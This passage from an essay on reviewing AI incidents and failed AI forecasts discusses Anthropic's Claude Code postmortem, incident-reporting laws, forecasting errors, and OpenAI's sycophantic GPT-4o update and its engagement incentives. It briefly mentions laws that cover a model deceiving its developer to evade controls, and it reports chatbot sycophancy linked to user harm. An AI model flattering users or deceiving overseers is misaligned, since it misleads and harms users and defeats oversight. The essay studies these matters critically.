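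The explanation of the reasoning bug is a good example of what a blameless review can do. The change that caused the bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. An unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the same version as customers, which is sensible given how it missed the problem. It also credited users who had posted specific, reproducible examples, which shows that critics outside a company can supply evidence even when they can't see its logs.

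Anthropic chose to lower the default reasoning effort to medium for speed, even though its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at that setting. It now calls this the wrong trade-off. But in the same post it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". A customer could fairly object to that, because although the model hadn't changed, Anthropic had knowingly made the tool's default performance a little worse.

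*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users suspected the real reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems had "specific technical causes". Both statements could be true, since a shortage can make a company more eager to save computing power without anyone deciding to cheat customers. The postmortem would have been more convincing if it had said whether capacity affected the March decision.

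Nolan also reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One user wrote afterwards that they appreciated the postmortem but didn't trust that all the issues were fixed. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits, a modest repair, but its earlier denials had already weakened the trust that a postmortem depends on.

### Who answers after an AI incident

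Accounts as detailed as these seem to be rare. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. Since 2023, its editors have tried to tag official responses from the organisations that built or used each system. Of 163 reports with the tag, only five were official responses, and none had enough technical detail to help another developer avoid the same mistake. The other tagged reports mostly recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers did, or how companies answered journalists' questions. In those answers, companies often blamed the user or another firm. The database may miss some company postmortems because it depends on people submitting them.

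Richards and colleagues conclude that knowing who was responsible doesn't make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of the 48 incidents with a tagged response (about 16, when 22 would have matched the overall rate). Chance could produce this gap, and most of the tags recorded other people's reactions anyway.

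In one of their comparisons, Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to ordinary users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when a later incident harmed an organisation. Companies also gave fuller responses where an existing law or regulator could compel them. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that voluntary reviews may serve ordinary users worst, because those users have the least power to demand them.

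An outside investigator would need more than press reports. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a method for investigating incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Investigators would look for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances of its use, and how it handled the task. Ezell and colleagues give the GPT-4o update as an example of a problem in design and training.

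To test such explanations, investigators would need activity logs, documentation, access to the system and information about the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep these records and give them to investigators on request. A company could then share sensitive material, such as a user's browsing history, with investigators without publishing it. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, including who approved a change and how staff could raise concerns. Investigators could use such records to check whether anyone flagged sycophancy before OpenAI's launch.

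Some governments now require companies to report AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the European Union's AI Act, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York has adopted California's definition of a reportable incident. These laws mostly cover severe harm, although California's also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A chatbot that flatters millions of people would be hard to fit under either definition unless somebody traced a serious injury to it. AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses like the one pilots have had for decades.

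### Reviewing a failed forecast

Forecasts are easier for opponents to review together. Both sides have usually written down a probability and a date, nobody needs access to a company's servers, and each forecaster is free to change how they make the next prediction. Sometimes both sides also got the same thing wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to be settled from its 2022 contest between specialists and superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across three benchmark tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per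 cent.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. The AI figures therefore give specialists little basis for claiming that the sceptics had been wrong about AI all along. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so "expect faster progress" would be a poor general lesson. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. The four AI results may also reflect one mistake repeated four times, because whatever makes models better at one test probably helps with the others.

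Later forecasts of AI have mostly missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Nobody can yet say whether they are right, but any forecaster who has changed their mind could already explain what surprised them.

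Explaining a mistake takes more than admitting it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to explain one in its review of predictions for 2025. The median forecaster had underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 percentage points. A few dozen people had written down their reasons, which suggested two causes. Some had misjudged AI by not projecting the existing trend forward. Others had misjudged AI companies, expecting them to avoid reporting high scores because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI couldn't have distinguished these causes from the scores alone.

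Reviewers can also divide a forecast into its parts, so that people can learn from checking them against data before the predicted date arrives. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a model whose predicted date for human-level AI now seems too late. It draws on a report card that compared an updated version's assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025.

Many people prefer to score each revision of a forecast as a win or a loss for a camp. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did this when the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, moved its dates later. He concluded in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that human-level AI was not coming during Donald Trump's second term "and never was". FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that two of the scenario's authors had moved their dates earlier again by early 2026. Marcus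 also asked why people hadn't taken dissenters seriously, which is a good question to ask in a review of any failed forecast, whether it was his or someone else's.

Even the size of a forecast revision can be unclear. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers compared its old most likely date with a new median, which is a different quantity. It admits that it hadn't displayed the matching figures prominently.

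A joint review of the Olympiad forecast might therefore ask:

1. What exactly did each person predict, when, and with what probability?
2. What evidence did they have at the time, and what reasons did they write down?
3. Which assumption failed? For example, did they misjudge the trend, the effort that companies would make, or the difficulty of the problems?
4. Who gave the result a higher probability, and how did the others respond to their reasons?
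5. What would a forecaster have needed to see in 2022 to put the chance at 50 per cent?
6. Which of their other forecasts rest on the same assumption, and should those change too?
7. Where did the same people err in the opposite direction?
8. What will each of them do differently, and when will they check whether it helped?

The sixth question matters most for the dispute over AI risk. A sceptic might have doubted the Olympiad result because she expected slow progress on hard reasoning, and her low estimate of extinction risk might rest on the same expectation. Or she might think AI will improve quickly but remain easy to control, in which case the result should hardly change her estimate.

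The two groups could also agree now on what will trigger a joint review, much as Google defines its postmortem triggers in advance. For example, they might review any event to which both had given less than a 10 per cent chance, which would have included the Olympiad result.

### When good faith is in doubt

A critic could object that blameless reviews suit powerful companies. If reviewers assume that everyone at OpenAI meant well, they may never look at what the company stood to gain from a chatbot that people found hard to stop using. The company would get credit for candour while keeping the incentives that led to the problem.

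Safety researchers address this by recording incentives as contributing causes. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, accept the usual assumption that people who run a system act in good faith, but also treat incentives as a hazard. They report that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, but nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

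A review of the GPT-4o update could likewise record that OpenAI used the return rate as a measure of success and chose a version that did well on it. Reviewers wouldn't need to decide whether anyone was greedy, because the return rate could have influenced the decision even if everyone sincerely thought that returning users were satisfied. OpenAI's spokesperson argues roughly that people's return shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

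This answers the objection only if somebody records the incentives and can change them. OpenAI wrote its own account and didn't mention that users had returned more often with the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned employees of intense competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had released a safer model, so the goal doesn't prove that it had learned nothing. But reviewers who listed the pursuit of usage as a cause would have had to recommend some limit on it.

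Even people who recommend good faith find it hard to extend to a rival group. Kroll and colleagues describe the movement concerned with existential risk from AI as organised, influential and inclined to ignore the lessons of safety science. They don't ask why the concern makes sense to the people who hold it, although they would ask that kind of question about the operators of a failed power station.

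A company can also misuse the idea of hindsight bias by claiming that a danger became obvious only afterwards. Dated records are the best check on this. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and her colleagues had debated people's emotional dependence on chatbots in memos and Slack messages years earlier. An investigator could use those messages to establish what they had predicted without relying on memory.

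An independent investigation with the power to demand records is better than a voluntary review when the harm is serious, one party controls the evidence, and people dispute basic facts, such as whether testers warned OpenAI about sycophancy. It is also better when a company has a history of deception, as the tobacco firms did. A voluntary review would only have given those firms another way to publish misleading results.

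Some cases belong in court, because a review can't award compensation or punish a company that knowingly disregarded a serious danger. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life, sued in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It might have disclosed this without the lawsuit, but it hadn't done so in its account of the April update.

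Lawsuits also give employees a reason to keep quiet, which is the problem blameless reviews are supposed to solve. One compromise would be to let courts use logs, memos and release records, which exist whether or not anyone confesses, while investigators keep their interviews confidential. In many places, only a change in the law could make that confidentiality reliable, because a judge could otherwise order the company to hand over the interviews.
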